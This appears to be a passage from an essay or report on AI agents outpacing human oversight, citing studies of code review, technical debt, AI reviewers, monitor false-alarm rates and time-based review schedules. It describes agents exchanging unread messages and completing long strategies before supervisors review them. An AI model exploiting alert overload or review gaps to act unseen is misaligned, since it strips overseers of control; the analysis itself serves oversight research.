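One person reading a message a minute for eight hours a day would need about 146 working days to read all 70,000 messages. METR's investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as "often-unreliable". The late discovery also reflects poor monitoring, because someone could have found out that agents were exchanging messages without reading all of them.

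### Where speed stops helping

Software companies record each stage of their work, so they offer some of the best evidence of what happens when AI speeds up one stage more than the next. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The chief measured output in *pull requests*, proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually review before accepting. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

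The company roughly reached its target after ten months. Pull requests increased faster than the number of reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| | Early 2025 | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
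| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The review bound predicts the fall in written comments quite well. If each reviewer comments on as many pull requests as before, the share with comments should fall from 39% to about 19% (39% × 1.5/3.1). The typical reviewer did keep commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

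This caused no visible drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and are a poor guide to whether the code will be hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was keen on AI and put no limit on its use, so its gains were probably larger than most firms could expect.

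Developers can write much more code with AI tools while finishing only somewhat more products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Those who had adopted all three generations of AI coding tools recorded 180% more changes to code and worked on 50% more projects, but made only 30% more releases. Four large app marketplaces gained new apps, but total use of new apps did not rise.

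The comparison slightly exaggerates how much of the gain disappears. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, notes that the researchers did not estimate the newest tools' effect on releases because those tools, which work without supervision, cannot release software themselves. Without those tools, changes to code increased by 140%, still far above 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by human work at later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and this human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model has one stage and gives both inputs equal weight. If A is the amount of code and H is the human effort, output is

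(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

When A and H are both 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%. Even unlimited code could not raise output further unless people also did more or AI took over their part of the work.

A company therefore has a strong financial reason to remove the human stages, but those are the stages at which a person looks at the work. By the end of the period, the company He and colleagues studied had begun to let some changes through with AI review and automatic approval.

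The effects of hurried work may also appear much later. The management scholar Edward Anderson, in *Workers Better — And Organizations Worse*, describes a self-confessed poor programmer who used AI to produce 7,000 lines of code in five minutes. Anderson and colleagues interviewed people in the software industry and simulated AI-assisted programming to study *technical debt*, the shortcuts that save time now but make later work harder. In long projects, especially those involving old code, accumulated shortcuts cancelled much of the early gain from AI. Inexperienced workers gained most at first but were less able to spot the shortcuts, so Anderson thinks organizations that employ many of them should rely on AI less.

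These results come from simulations, so they show what follows from the researchers' assumptions rather than what has happened in actual firms. Data from He and colleagues fit the simulations in one respect. Adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44% in newer collections of code but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could have been due to chance. The newer collections also used more modern technology, so the age of the code may not explain the difference.

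Another simulation, by Anderson and different colleagues, showed a similar pattern with a different cause. *AI: Not Always a Team Player*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that the simulated teams at first became 12.5 times as productive, began to decline after six months, and had fallen to about three times their original productivity three years later. AI had helped each person specialize so quickly that team members no longer understood one another's work. An orchestrator could have the same problem if its workers produced more than it could take in.

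### Whether AI can supervise AI

If AI can do the work faster than people can check it, perhaps AI should do the checking. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that because AI produces text faster than people can read it, AI will eventually both write and review scientific papers, and that researchers should plan for this now. An operator who needs 25 times as many reviews can start more copies of a reviewing model, so m can grow along with N and k.

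Some supervision does not need a model. A fixed limit on spending or deletions can act as fast as the workers do, and one linked to Knight's trading program would probably have prevented most of the firm's loss. But a limit covers only what somebody thought to measure, and the workers could respect every limit while their tasks together caused harm.

Work that calls for judgement needs a supervising model. The supervisor must detect faults that the workers miss, but it may tend to miss the same ones. It also needs enough information about the whole plan to recognize a harmful step, and it must report any it finds.

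Even a model that meets these conditions can produce more warnings than people can handle. Suppose the 50 workers take 1,000 actions an hour, one of which is harmful. A supervising model that flags 90% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones sends about 51 warnings an hour, fewer than 2% of them correct. The person who can examine 40 actions an hour still cannot keep up. If the model flagged only 1% of harmless actions, she would receive about 11 warnings an hour and could examine them all. The operator might instead let the model block actions itself, but at the 5% rate it would block about 50 harmless actions an hour, and the operator would soon want to make it more lenient.

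Evidence on AI reviewers of scientific papers is partly encouraging. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. When AI reviewers raised a point that no human reviewer had, it was correct 82% of the time. But AI reviewers shared about 21% of their specific criticisms with one another, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers, and a panel of three AI reviewers made only about half of a human panel's criticisms. The paper recommends adding AI reviewers to human panels rather than replacing the human reviewers.

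An operator can also pause AI workers while people catch up. This is easier than sending employees home for a month, because AI workers need no wages and will not look for other jobs. But pausing them gives up some of the speed that made them attractive, and a firm may be reluctant to do that if its competitors carry on.

### Long plans in a short time

Speed also shortens the time a plan takes. Demirer told Eastwood that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day. If a day's work takes ten minutes, three years of work at 250 days a year takes 125 hours, or a little over five days without a break. A more modest example is the browser that Cursor's agents wrote in about a week.

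Most plans will not shrink this much, because they partly depend on events outside the organization. Courts sit on fixed dates, and customers need time to change their habits. The water agency's new pipes will still take decades to wear out, so its forty-year plan cannot be finished in weeks, although the surveys, designs and contracts for it might be. Plans that mainly involve writing software, sending messages and moving money have fewer such delays.

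A limit measured in days therefore restricts an AI agent less than it restricts a person. An agent that considers only the next two weeks looks myopic by human standards, but in that time it might complete what a firm would call a long-term strategy. Its supervisors would learn of the strategy at the next quarterly review, when the agent had already finished carrying it out.

Supervisors could schedule reviews by the amount of work done instead of by date, for example after every 1,000 consequential actions. A group of 50 workers who each take 20 such actions an hour would then need a review every hour.
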